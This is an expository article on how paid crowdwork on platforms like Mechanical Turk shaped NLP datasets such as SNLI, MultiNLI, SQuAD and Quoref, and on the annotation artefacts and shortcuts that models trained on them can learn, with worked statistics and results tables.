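# Crowdwork in supervised NLP datasets and the artefacts it can pass into instruction-tuned models

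## Crowdwork, labelled datasets and instruction tuning

Crowdwork is paid work split into small tasks and given out to many people over an online platform. Crowdworkers do the tasks, and the requester is the researcher or company that designs and pays for them. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, requesters use crowdwork to judge their programs' output and to build datasets. A dataset here is a large collection of examples, such as questions with their answers or reviews marked as positive or negative, from which a program can learn a task.

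Developers later rewrote many of these datasets as instructions and answers, and trained language models on them so that the models would do what a user asks. The rewritten data kept any artefacts of the original crowdwork, and researchers have since tried to find out to what extent the models learned them.

Amazon's Mechanical Turk was the dominant platform for most of this history. It launched in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 registered workers, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* by Kauffman (2026), who had relied on it for a full-time living. In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) examined 6,776 papers from three leading NLP conferences held between 2015 and 2020. They found 703 that used crowdworkers, with Mechanical Turk used for 80% of the tasks. In August 2026 Amazon announced that it would close the platform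 on 30 September, though the datasets built with it remain.

### A task from the worker's side

The unit of work on Mechanical Turk was the "human intelligence task", or HIT. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, a worker chose a HIT from a list, accepted it, worked against a visible timer and submitted the result. The site then offered another HIT of the same kind. The requester had 30 days to approve and pay for the work or reject it. Amazon took no part in that decision. The submitted answers belonged to the requester.

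What workers saw depended on the requester. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) wanted questions about Wikipedia articles whose answers were stretches of the article's text. Their worker guidelines consisted of a sample paragraph with good and bad questions and an explanation of each judgement. One task screen shows a paragraph about oxygen, headed "Paragraph 1 of 43", with instructions to spend around four minutes writing five questions and highlighting the shortest possible answer to each. The requesters also reminded workers to avoid the paragraph's wording, disabled copy and paste to enforce this, and encouraged hard questions. The pay was $9 an hour, which at the suggested pace comes to 60 cents a paragraph, or 12 cents for the 48 seconds spent on each question and its answer. A worker who completed the oxygen article would have written around 200 questions in just under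 three hours.

Other requesters set quite different terms. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) paid writers $2.00 per question, based on an estimate that implies eight minutes each, ten times the SQuAD allowance. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) paid workers to compare pairs of sentences, at two cents and roughly eight seconds per comparison. SQuAD and these two projects all calculated their rates from an hourly wage, but the platform required only one cent per task, however long the task took. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) cites an earlier estimate that the median worker earned $1.77 an hour.

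Payment per item rewards speed. A worker who finds a type of question that requesters approve and that takes 20 seconds to write earns more by writing it again than by thinking of a new one. Data workers outside Mechanical Turk also face time pressure. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers employed by contractors for technology companies, found median pay of $15 an hour. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

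Requesters guard against careless work at several points, starting with who can take the task. Rajpurkar and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States or Canada with at least 1,000 past tasks and a 97% acceptance rate. The two-cent comparisons were open only to workers with 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Because of such filters, a worker whose task is rejected loses the fee and, as their approval rate falls, access to later tasks. Workers in the survey by Huang and colleagues resented rejections that came without an explanation, and one complained that requesters "often skimp on" examples or give only obvious ones. To avoid rejection, a worker in that position will probably stay close to whatever examples the guidelines do contain.

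During the task, requesters can mix in control items whose answers they already know. In the checking stage of *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, about one task in ten was a control. Workers who got at least 80% of these right received a 50-cent bonus, and the requesters barred anyone below 60% from later rounds. After the task, requesters can have several people label the same item and take the majority label, or pay a second group to check the first group's work.

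Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 314 papers that introduced text datasets with some human labelling, writing or checking. Of these, 41% reported using a separate checking step, 26% filtered workers by their past work, 18% used a qualification test and 9% used control items. Klie and colleagues rated the overall effort as subpar in 30%. They could count only what each paper reported, so actual practice may have been somewhat better.

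### Why NLP turned to crowdwork

Before crowdwork platforms existed, researchers hired experts or linguistics students to label text, which was slow and expensive. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested whether non-experts on Mechanical Turk could do the same job. They collected ten non-expert labels for every item in five tasks that already had expert labels, paying $25.82 in total for 21,690 labels.

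Snow and colleagues' best-known figure is that, on average, four non-expert labels match one expert label. It comes from a task in which people rated 100 news headlines for six emotions on a scale from 0 to 100, and for how positive or negative the headline was overall. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. Snow and colleagues first measured how well one expert's ratings correlated with the average of the other five. They then averaged the ratings of two, three or more non-experts and looked for the smallest group whose average correlated with the experts' ratings at least as well as a single expert's did.

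Four was the average over all seven scales, but the number needed varied widely. Two non-experts were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while surprise took nine and even ten were not enough for fear. The expert benchmark was also rather low on some scales. On anger, for example, a single expert correlated with the other experts at only 0.46.

Most of the remaining tasks gave similar results. In textual entailment, where the worker decides whether one sentence follows from another, the majority vote of ten workers was right 89.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time. Workers also chose which of three senses the word "president" had in 177 passages, and their majority differed from the expert label once, in a case where the expert label was wrong.

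Snow and colleagues also trained simple emotion predictors on the labels. For five of the seven scales, a predictor trained on one set of non-expert labels did better on average than one trained on a single expert's labels. They suggest this may be because every individual is biased, experts included, and a set of labels from several people mixes their biases and partly cancels them.

I find no reason in these results to doubt crowdworkers as such, and the economics were overwhelming.

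Averaging workers' labels removes the errors they make independently but leaves the errors they share. If an ambiguous line in the guidelines misleads ten workers in the same way, all ten will vote for the same wrong label. Snow and colleagues also restricted their study to tasks with a multiple-choice or numeric answer, so they did not test writing. Eight years later, crowdworkers were paid to write more than 100,000 questions for SQuAD.

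### Choosing a label and writing a text

Shmueli and colleagues sort crowdwork in NLP into labelling (34% of tasks), evaluation (43%) and production (23%). Workers choose a category or score for existing text in labelling and evaluation, whereas in production they write the text themselves.

Crowdworkers who choose labels for existing text can affect only the labels, which may be careless or may reflect one reading of an ambiguous sentence or one culture's idea of an insult. Workers who write the text leave traces in it, such as favourite words, a usual length, a few sentence patterns and the topics that come to mind first. These traces are especially informative when the requester fixes the label in advance and asks for a text to fit it, as happened in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a first sentence makes a second one true, false or neither. Any habit a worker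 has when writing "false" sentences then becomes a clue to the label "false".

The quality checks suit choosing much better than writing. When two people label the same items, a requester can calculate how far they agree beyond chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two workers sort comments into harmless and abusive, and each calls 90% of them harmless. Chance alone gives agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the comments. If they in fact agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, a good deal less impressive than the raw figure.

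Klie and colleagues point out that agreement measures and majority votes usually do not apply to written text, because two people asked to write a question about oxygen will write different questions, and both can be fine. A requester can instead ask a second worker whether the text is correct. A formulaic sentence that fits its label passes this check, even if it is the five-hundredth built on the same pattern, because checkers see one item at a time and the repetition shows only across the whole collection.

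### Training sets, test sets and shortcuts

In supervised learning, a training procedure adjusts a program until its answers to a set of examples come close to the right answers supplied with them. Researchers then test the program on examples they held back, to find out whether it has learned anything general. The training and test examples usually come from the same collection. For example, Rajpurkar and colleagues split their Wikipedia articles at random, with 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for the final test.

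Splitting the data by article guards against plain memorising, because the test articles are new to the model. But crowdworkers wrote the training and test questions under the same guidelines, on the same form and for the same pay. Because the data was not also split by worker, one person's questions could appear in both sets.

An annotation artefact is a pattern in a dataset that comes from how people collected the data rather than from the task the data is meant to represent. A shortcut is a rule that a model learns from such a pattern, which works on data with the artefact and fails on data without it. For example, suppose a chemistry teacher writes true-or-false quizzes and adds qualifications such as "at normal pressure" to make sure the true statements are true. This makes the true statements longer than the false ones. The extra length is an artefact of how the teacher writes, and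 a student who marks every long statement "true" is using a shortcut.

If the rule is right for 80% of the teacher's statements, a pupil who relies on it scores 80% on both the practice quizzes and the final exam, because the same teacher wrote them. Another pupil may also score 80% by knowing some chemistry. Their marks differ only on an exam written by somebody else, in which a statement's length is unrelated to its truth and the first pupil drops to 50%.

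A model's high score on a test set from the same collection as its training data may partly reflect artefacts that the two share. A newly collected test set can contain the same artefacts. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) repeated the SQuAD task with new crowdworkers, using the original directions and interface but limiting each worker to five paragraphs. Such a test set can show whether a model depends on the habits of particular workers, but not whether it depends on habits that the directions or interface encourage, because those would recur in the new questions.

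### From base model to instruction-tuned model

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers train a base model only to continue text, mostly from the web and books. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, as in an exam paper.

Instruction tuning turns such a model into one that reliably answers. It is supervised finetuning (further training of an existing model) on pairs of instructions and answers. Some pairs come from older labelled datasets that researchers rewrote with templates, and others from people paid to write the answers an assistant should give.

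For an instruction $x$ and an answer made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model assigns to a token, given the instruction and the answer so far. The sum covers the answer tokens only. The model reads the instruction, but this loss does not train it to produce one.

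For example, an instruction might read "Is this review positive or negative? The soup was cold and the waiter forgot us." The answer in the dataset has two tokens, the word "negative" and a marker that ends the answer. If the model assigns the word a probability of 0.5 and then the end marker a probability of 0.8, the loss with natural logarithms is 0.693 + 0.223 = 0.916. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise both probabilities. If they reach 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.105 + 0.051, or about 0.157.

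The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the answer tokens, not on why it assigns them. If the crowdworkers behind a dataset kept their negative reviews short, a model can lower its loss by linking "negative" to complaints, to short reviews, or to both. The same training step also raises the probability of the end marker after "negative", which makes one-word answers more likely whether or not a user would have wanted an explanation.

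Klie and colleagues argue that finetuning data should contain as few biases as possible, so that the resulting models are accurate and trustworthy. This is sensible advice, but how much a given bias matters depends on whether the model learns it, which the training loss alone does not determine. A base model has already learned a great deal about complaints before it is finetuned on labelled reviews, so it may rely little on a clue as crude as length. Instruction tuning also mixes many datasets, and a clue that helps on one can mislead on another. A finetuned model may also show a bias that looks like an artefact of its finetuning data but was already present in the base model.

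Finding a regularity in a crowdworked dataset does not show that a model finetuned on that dataset has learned it. Stronger evidence would be that the finetuned model follows the regularity on new text where it no longer predicts the right answer, and that a comparison model follows it less. The comparison model could be the base model or a copy finetuned on data without the artefact.

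## How writing examples to order gives away the label

In natural language inference, each example pairs a first sentence, the premise, with a second, the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither. Before 2015, even one of the larger hand-labelled collections had only about 10,000 pairs, too few to train a neural network well. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers wrote its hypotheses, each to fit a label the requesters had chosen beforehand.

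### One caption, three sentences

SNLI workers saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote three new captions, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The guidelines gave one worked example, for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the false one "The pets are sitting on a couch".

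There were two good reasons for this design. Every worker wrote one sentence of each kind, so the three labels came out equally common. The photo also settled whether two sentences described the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both describe the same boat and neutral if they don't. A worker who pictures one photo will assume it is the same boat.

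Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used almost the same task for MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten kinds of American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission report. For each premise, the 387 workers, hired through the platform Hybrid, again wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be and one that was definitely incorrect.

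Both teams showed some of the finished pairs to four more workers and asked them for a label. The majority label matched the author's in 91.2% of the checked pairs in SNLI and 92.6% in MultiNLI, so both datasets are well made by the usual standards.

### What the workers wrote

The easiest way to write a sentence that must be true is to repeat the caption with less detail. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that SNLI's entailed hypotheses tend to use general words, such as "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar and "outdoors" for a beach. Exact numbers become "some" or "at least", and men and women become people.

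A neutral sentence has to add something the caption neither confirms nor rules out. Workers added adjectives such as "tall", "sad" and "popular", or gave a reason or purpose. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was selling them to help provide for her family.

Crowdworkers had two easy ways to write a contradiction. They could deny the caption with "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", or they could have the people in it do something that conflicts with the caption, such as sleeping, which rules out almost anything people do in photos. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) lists ten words that point strongly to contradiction in SNLI. Three refer to sleeping and four to universal negation ("Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty"). "Cat" is also on the list, probably because so many of the photos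 show dogs.

Longer phrases can be stronger clues than single words. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched the training data for short word patterns and calculated how often each appeared with a given label. In SNLI, examples containing "tall human" are labelled neutral 99.7% of the time. The odd phrase combines two worker habits, generalising a man or woman to a human and adding a detail, here height, that the caption did not mention.

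Hypothesis length also differs by label. Gururangan and colleagues report that neutral hypotheses in SNLI have a median length of nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

MultiNLI's varied sources weakened some of these habits, including the one involving length, but negation still tended to signal contradiction. Williams and colleagues had noticed this in their own dataset, where 48% of the development pairs that contain a negation are contradictions, compared with about a third under an even split. Such pairs make up 31% of the development set, against 5% in SNLI.

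Careful workers can produce these patterns too. Each sentence does what the guidelines ask, and because workers are paid per item, they have a reason to reuse a method that works on any caption. Poliak and colleagues point out that the task neither guided workers towards less obvious contradictions nor rewarded them for finding any.

The guidelines' own example may have contributed. "There are animals outdoors" has two of the typical entailment words and drops the number of dogs. "To catch a stick" is a purpose clause, and "sitting on a couch" replaces one activity with a more restful one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports counts that fit this. The phrase "sitting on" occurs 5,774 times in SNLI's hypotheses, 58% of them in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably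 primed the workers. That is plausible, but nobody collected SNLI again with a different example, and people asked to contradict a caption about running dogs might well think of a couch unprompted.

### Guessing the label without the premise

These habits matter only if they are regular enough to predict labels. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple text classifier that counts words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. A hypothesis shouldn't be enough to determine the label, because whether "a man is asleep" is true depends on the premise. If the hypotheses contained no clues, a classifier could do no better than always choosing the most common label, which gives 34.3% accuracy on SNLI and about 35% on MultiNLI.

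FastText reached 67.0% on SNLI. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% for genres that appear in the training set and 52.3% for genres that do not. The small difference between the two MultiNLI figures suggests that the clues come mostly from how people write to order and depend little on the subject.

Gururangan and colleagues somewhat overstate the effect when they conclude that artefacts are enough to classify two thirds of SNLI, because random guessing among three labels is right a third of the time. If fastText recognised the label for a share $k$ of the hypotheses and guessed the rest, then $k + (1-k)/3 = 0.67$, and $k$ is about one half. The same calculation for MultiNLI gives roughly 30%. Both shares are still large, since it should be impossible to tell the label from the hypothesis alone.

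Poliak and colleagues ran a similar test on ten datasets, using a neural network that saw only the hypotheses. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI, the only two datasets in which workers had written the hypotheses. In five of the others, people had judged existing pairs, and the remaining three were converted automatically from older datasets. On four of these eight, the network did no better than always choosing the most common label.

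The comparison does not isolate the effect of writing examples to order, because SNLI and MultiNLI are also by far the largest of the ten datasets, and a classifier needs many examples to pick up faint clues. The five judged datasets have between 5,000 and 30,000 pairs each. Poliak and colleagues see no general trend by method of construction.

The classifier can also succeed for other reasons. It scored 86.6%, against a baseline of 65.4%, on a converted dataset in which many hypotheses state that somebody or something was sentient. Experts are sentient and campaigns are not, whatever the premise says, so a model can get these right by learning a fact about the world. That is not really a fault of the data collection. For SNLI, the word lists are better evidence than the score that the writing task gave away the label, since no fact about the world explains why a hypothesis that mentions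 cats should be false.

A low score from a hypothesis-only classifier is weak evidence that a dataset is free of artefacts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed a version of SNLI in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together determine the label, but neither predicts it alone. A hypothesis-only classifier can't exploit this pattern, but a model given both sentences can label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

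Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real data. Their hypothesis-only version of BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 70.1% on SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so the model could solve 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. For instance, it could recognise the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction when the noun was "camera", because children in captions with cameras are usually smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact, though it could also be called a reasonable guess.

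Researchers found the same kind of clue outside NLI. In the Story Cloze task, a program reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. Poliak and colleagues recount that an earlier team got the best result at the time with a simple classifier that used only the writing style of the endings. In question answering, too, models trained on only part of the input can score far above the baseline.

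### Finding the words that give the label away

A classifier's score shows that clues exist without showing what they are. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word $w$ and a label $c$ occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Take an invented dataset of 300,000 hypotheses, 100,000 for each label. Suppose that "nobody" occurs in 1,000 of them, of which 980 are contradictions, 10 entailments and 10 neutral. If the word had no connection with the label, about 333 would be contradictions. The formula gives

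$$\log \frac{980/300{,}000}{(1{,}000/300{,}000) \times (1/3)} = \log 2.94 \approx 1.08$$

with natural logarithms. The maximum is log 3, or about 1.10, for a word that occurs only in contradictions.

A word that occurs only once in the dataset, by chance in a contradiction, has the maximum PMI and would rank above "nobody". Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each word's count in each of the three classes before calculating PMI. This lowers the PMI of "nobody" only to 0.91 (1,080 contradictions out of 1,300), but lowers that of the one-off word almost to zero (101 out of 301).

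The invented figures for "nobody" are, if anything, too cautious. In SNLI, the phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times according to Román Jaimes, every time in a contradiction. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions. But even the most telling words are fairly rare, so a handful of them could not produce a score of 67%. Gururangan and colleagues infer that workers used many different methods.

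### When should a word predict the label?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) define artefacts more strictly. They argue that no single word in a test of language understanding should carry any information about the label, and they call a task with this property a competency problem. In such a task, $p(y \mid x_i)$ is the same for every label $y$ given any word $x_i$, so each of the three labels in NLI has a probability of one third.

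A word's effect depends on the words around it. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews than in hostile ones, but a competent reader also understands "hardly amazing" and sarcasm. According to Gardner and colleagues, a model that relies on "amazing" has learned what reviewers tend to write rather than how sentences express an opinion.

Real data never satisfies the condition exactly, so they use a statistical test to decide when a deviation is too large to be chance. If a word occurs $n$ times, and a share $\hat{p}$ of these occurrences has a given label, the test statistic is

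$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

where $p_0$ is the share expected without any bias, here 1/3. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, which shrinks as $n$ grows. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and testing all of them at the usual thresholds would flag hundreds by luck. Gardner and colleagues divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which means that a word needs a $z$ of roughly 5.

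The invented "nobody", with 98% of 1,000 occurrences in contradictions, has a $z$ of 43. Now take a common word that occurs 10,000 times, 38% of them in neutral hypotheses. Its smoothed PMI is only 0.13, so it would sit far down Gururangan's list. But

$$z = \frac{0.38 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 10{,}000}} \approx 9.9$$

and the test flags it easily. A word with eight of its ten occurrences in contradictions has a $z$ of 3.1 and escapes.

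Many of the words the test finds in SNLI are common and mildly skewed. The two with the highest $z$ for neutral are "for" and "to", and the highest for entailment is "there". These look like results of the habits described above, since English purpose clauses begin with "to" and a bare "There are..." is an easy way to restate part of a caption.

Such words do not require a strong habit. Gardner and colleagues model a writer's bias as a kind of rejection. With two labels, imagine that a person draws examples from a perfectly balanced supply, and whenever a certain word comes up with the first label, throws the example away with probability $r$ and draws again. Of 200 examples with the word, 100 have each label at the start. The person keeps all 100 with the second label and $100(1-r)$ with the first, so the second label's share becomes

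$$\frac{100}{100 + 100(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If people reject the word one time in ten, this is 52.6%. Nobody would notice that in a hundred examples, where $z$ is about 0.5, but $z$ passes 5 after about 9,000 occurrences. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the skew, but makes it easier to detect and learn. Crowdworkers were paid so that SNLI could be large, and its size also makes its faint regularities usable.

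The test treats every occurrence of a word as an independent draw, but one worker may have written hundreds of hypotheses with the same favourite phrase, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. With enough data, a difference too small to matter will also pass any significance threshold.

The definition drew two replies in 2022. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that words can correlate with labels even when the people who wrote the text had no bias. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes it. The test flags both words, and only knowledge of the task shows that "pizza" is the problematic one.

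*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows that a dataset can still permit shortcuts when no single word predicts the label. In its example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs equally often with both labels, yet a model can memorise the four pairs and then fail on "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well only moves the problem to longer phrases, and a dataset balanced for phrases of every length would leave a model nothing to learn.

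Both replies seem right about language in general, but the strict definition suits NLI better than it suits film reviews. A review containing "amazing" is usually favourable because of what the word means. "The man is sleeping" is true after some captions and false after others. Sentences containing "sleeping" are false 86% of the time because of what workers chose to write, not because of the word's meaning.

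No individual example is at fault for an artefact. The hypothesis "The man is sleeping" really does contradict a caption in which he is inspecting a uniform. Gururangan and colleagues describe artefacts as a problem with the sample distribution, which makes them awkward to remove. If a requester deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains only in entailed and neutral hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels.

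### Whether models with both sentences use the clue

A hypothesis-only classifier has only the clues to go on, but a model that also receives the premise may not need them. Román Jaimes found that a small pretrained model scored 61.6% on SNLI from hypotheses alone and 89.4% with the premises. Román Jaimes argues that any accuracy up to 61.6% probably rests on spurious clues, but this doesn't follow, because a model given both sentences could be getting the same examples right by reading the premise.

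Gururangan and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities. They divided each test set into an "easy" part, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a "hard" part, which it had not. They then trained three strong NLI models of the time on the full training data, using both sentences. The MultiNLI figures here are for the kinds of text that also occur in training.

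| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

All three models score at least 20 points lower on the hard examples than on the easy ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artefacts and owe most of their success to the easy examples. But easy examples make up 67% of the SNLI test set, and their share of DIIN's correct answers there is only modestly higher, at about 72%.

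The hard scores should also be compared with 0%, because a model that followed only fastText's clues would get every hard example wrong by construction. DIIN got 72.7% of them right, so it must have used the premise a great deal. The drop still suggests that the clues lead models to wrong answers, though some of it may come from examples that workers labelled wrongly or debatably. In those cases the wording of the hypothesis often points to a different label, so the example is classed as hard.

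Better models narrowed the gap. On the same hard part of SNLI, Liu and colleagues measured 80.3% for BERT and 82.7% for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. They also built a smaller, harder set in which every strong word pattern points to a wrong label. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on this set and 98.9% on its easy counterpart.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They chose SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, then rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one example, the original premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis describes her riding it in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which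 makes the hypothesis true.

On 300 such examples, a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI gave the new label about 73% of the time. Accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would have kept its original answers. Some of the errors may be on debatable examples, since the two researchers' own labels agreed roughly 85% of the time (kappa 0.78). Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that hypothesis-only scores are no more than a warning sign. Their title overstates their results, which show that the model usually uses the premise but sometimes doesn't.

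Gardner and colleagues tested whether single words affect the predictions of a model trained on SNLI. They gave the model only one word at a time and compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ for a label with the 50 lowest. The high-$z$ words raised the model's probability for their label by 8 to 15 percentage points on average. This shows that the model had learned the skew, although it could behave differently on whole sentences because one-word inputs are so unnatural.

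The clearest sign that models rely on the hypothesis alone comes from MultiNLI. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced each premise with one drawn at random from another example. The two sentences are then unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". Twelve models finetuned on MultiNLI changed their answer in only 47% to 82% of cases.

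SNLI was unsuitable for this test because its captions are so alike that two random ones often seem to describe the same man. In a hand-checked sample, only 70% of the random pairs were truly neutral. On RTE, an older NLI dataset in which the hypothesis is a much weaker clue to the label, the models changed their answer at least 97% of the time. But models do not always rely on strong clues. Those finetuned on SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD, also changed their answer at least 97% of the time when the passage changed, even though partial inputs predict its answers well. The comparison probably makes question-answering models look less reliant on partial inputs than they are, because the answer is normally a stretch of the passage, and a model given a new passage can seldom repeat its old answer.

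Elazar and colleagues then added pairs with random premises, labelled neutral, to the MultiNLI training data, so that the same hypotheses appeared with more than one label. One model, T5-large, changed its answer 71.5% of the time after ordinary training and 99.7% of the time after training with the added pairs. Its accuracy on the normal development set stayed at 89.3%. The model had been able to use the premise all along, but the original training data did not require it to do so often enough.

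## How worker guidelines and a few prolific workers narrow the data

SNLI's guidelines contained one worked example. Nobody collected the dataset again with a different example, so the effect of the original remains a guess. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for the same kind of influence in 14 other datasets, most of them for question answering. They used the original worker guidelines, which two of the researchers had earlier helped gather as instructions for language models.

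### From the guideline examples to the dataset

For each dataset, Parmar and colleagues read the examples in the guidelines, about eight on average, and noted any sequence of two or more words that recurred. They merged near-identical sequences, took the most frequent as the dominant pattern, and counted how often it occurred in the finished dataset. On average, the dominant pattern appeared in 72.7% of the guideline examples, and in 59% of the training items and 62% of the test items that workers then wrote.

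The averages for guidelines and test items count the MC-TACO dataset five times because it has five parts. With each dataset counted once, they fall to about 65% and 56%. Some of the patterns are also very broad. In the science dataset SciQ, the pattern is "What" followed by a verb such as "is" or "does", and many science questions would be expected to begin that way. Across the 13 datasets with training data, the pattern's share of the guideline examples correlates with its share of the training items at about 0.5. Some of this correlation could arise simply because requesters and workers both choose the obvious phrase.

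Narrower patterns are stronger evidence of the guidelines' influence. For *Quoref*, Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted questions that a reader can answer only by working out that, say, "Unas" and "the final king of the Fifth Dynasty" are the same person. Their guidelines gave five examples of good questions about the pyramid of Unas, two of which begin "What is the name of the". Parmar and colleagues found this pattern, with small variations such as "full name", in 36% of all the guideline examples, 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions, so the workers used it more often than the requesters had. The task doesn't require this wording, since "Who" would usually work as well.

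For *DROP*, a dataset of questions that involve counting or arithmetic, the pattern is "How many" followed by "yards", "points", "field goals" or the like. It occurs in 70% of the guideline examples and 62.5% of the questions. But the examples were only one of several influences. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) chose passages full of numbers, many of them summaries of American football games. They accepted a number as an answer only if the question named a unit. They also rejected any question that a reading-comprehension model running in the background could answer, and that model was poor at arithmetic. Many workers would have written "How many yards" questions under these rules without seeing the examples.

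To isolate the effect of the examples, Parmar and colleagues asked ten NLP graduate students to write five questions per task, using the guidelines with and without the examples. The tasks were Quoref and the part of MC-TACO about how long events last.

| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Quoref: "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |
| MC-TACO: "how long" | 68% | 38% |

The number of different patterns also rose, from five to nine for Quoref and from four to ten for MC-TACO. The samples are tiny and the students were not crowdworkers, but the large drop on both tasks is decent evidence that examples narrow what people write.

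The students saw the examples too, but they used Quoref's most common phrase only about half as often as Quoref's workers did, so something besides the examples must have encouraged it. One possible cause is the small number of workers. Dasigi and colleagues selected just 21, who wrote about 1,160 questions each on average. At $7 for every ten questions, the workers had good reason to reuse a phrase that was quick to write.

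Requesters can get variety by showing workers more varied examples, as well as by leaving examples out. In *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017) paid Mechanical Turk workers to reword sentences and varied the examples they saw. They scored the correct rewordings from 0 to 100 by how far they departed from the original. The score was 55 when the examples changed only individual words, 63 when workers saw no examples, and 68 when the examples also rearranged the sentence. A bonus for sentences that nobody else had written made almost no difference. However, only 74% of the rewordings kept the original meaning after the varied examples, compared with 90% after the simple ones. A requester who cares mainly about correctness therefore has a reason to choose the word-level examples, even though they produce the narrowest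 data.

### Whether the pattern belongs to the task

A frequent phrase might simply be how people ask about a subject. "How long" is the usual English way to ask about duration, and the students began 38% of their duration questions with it even without examples.

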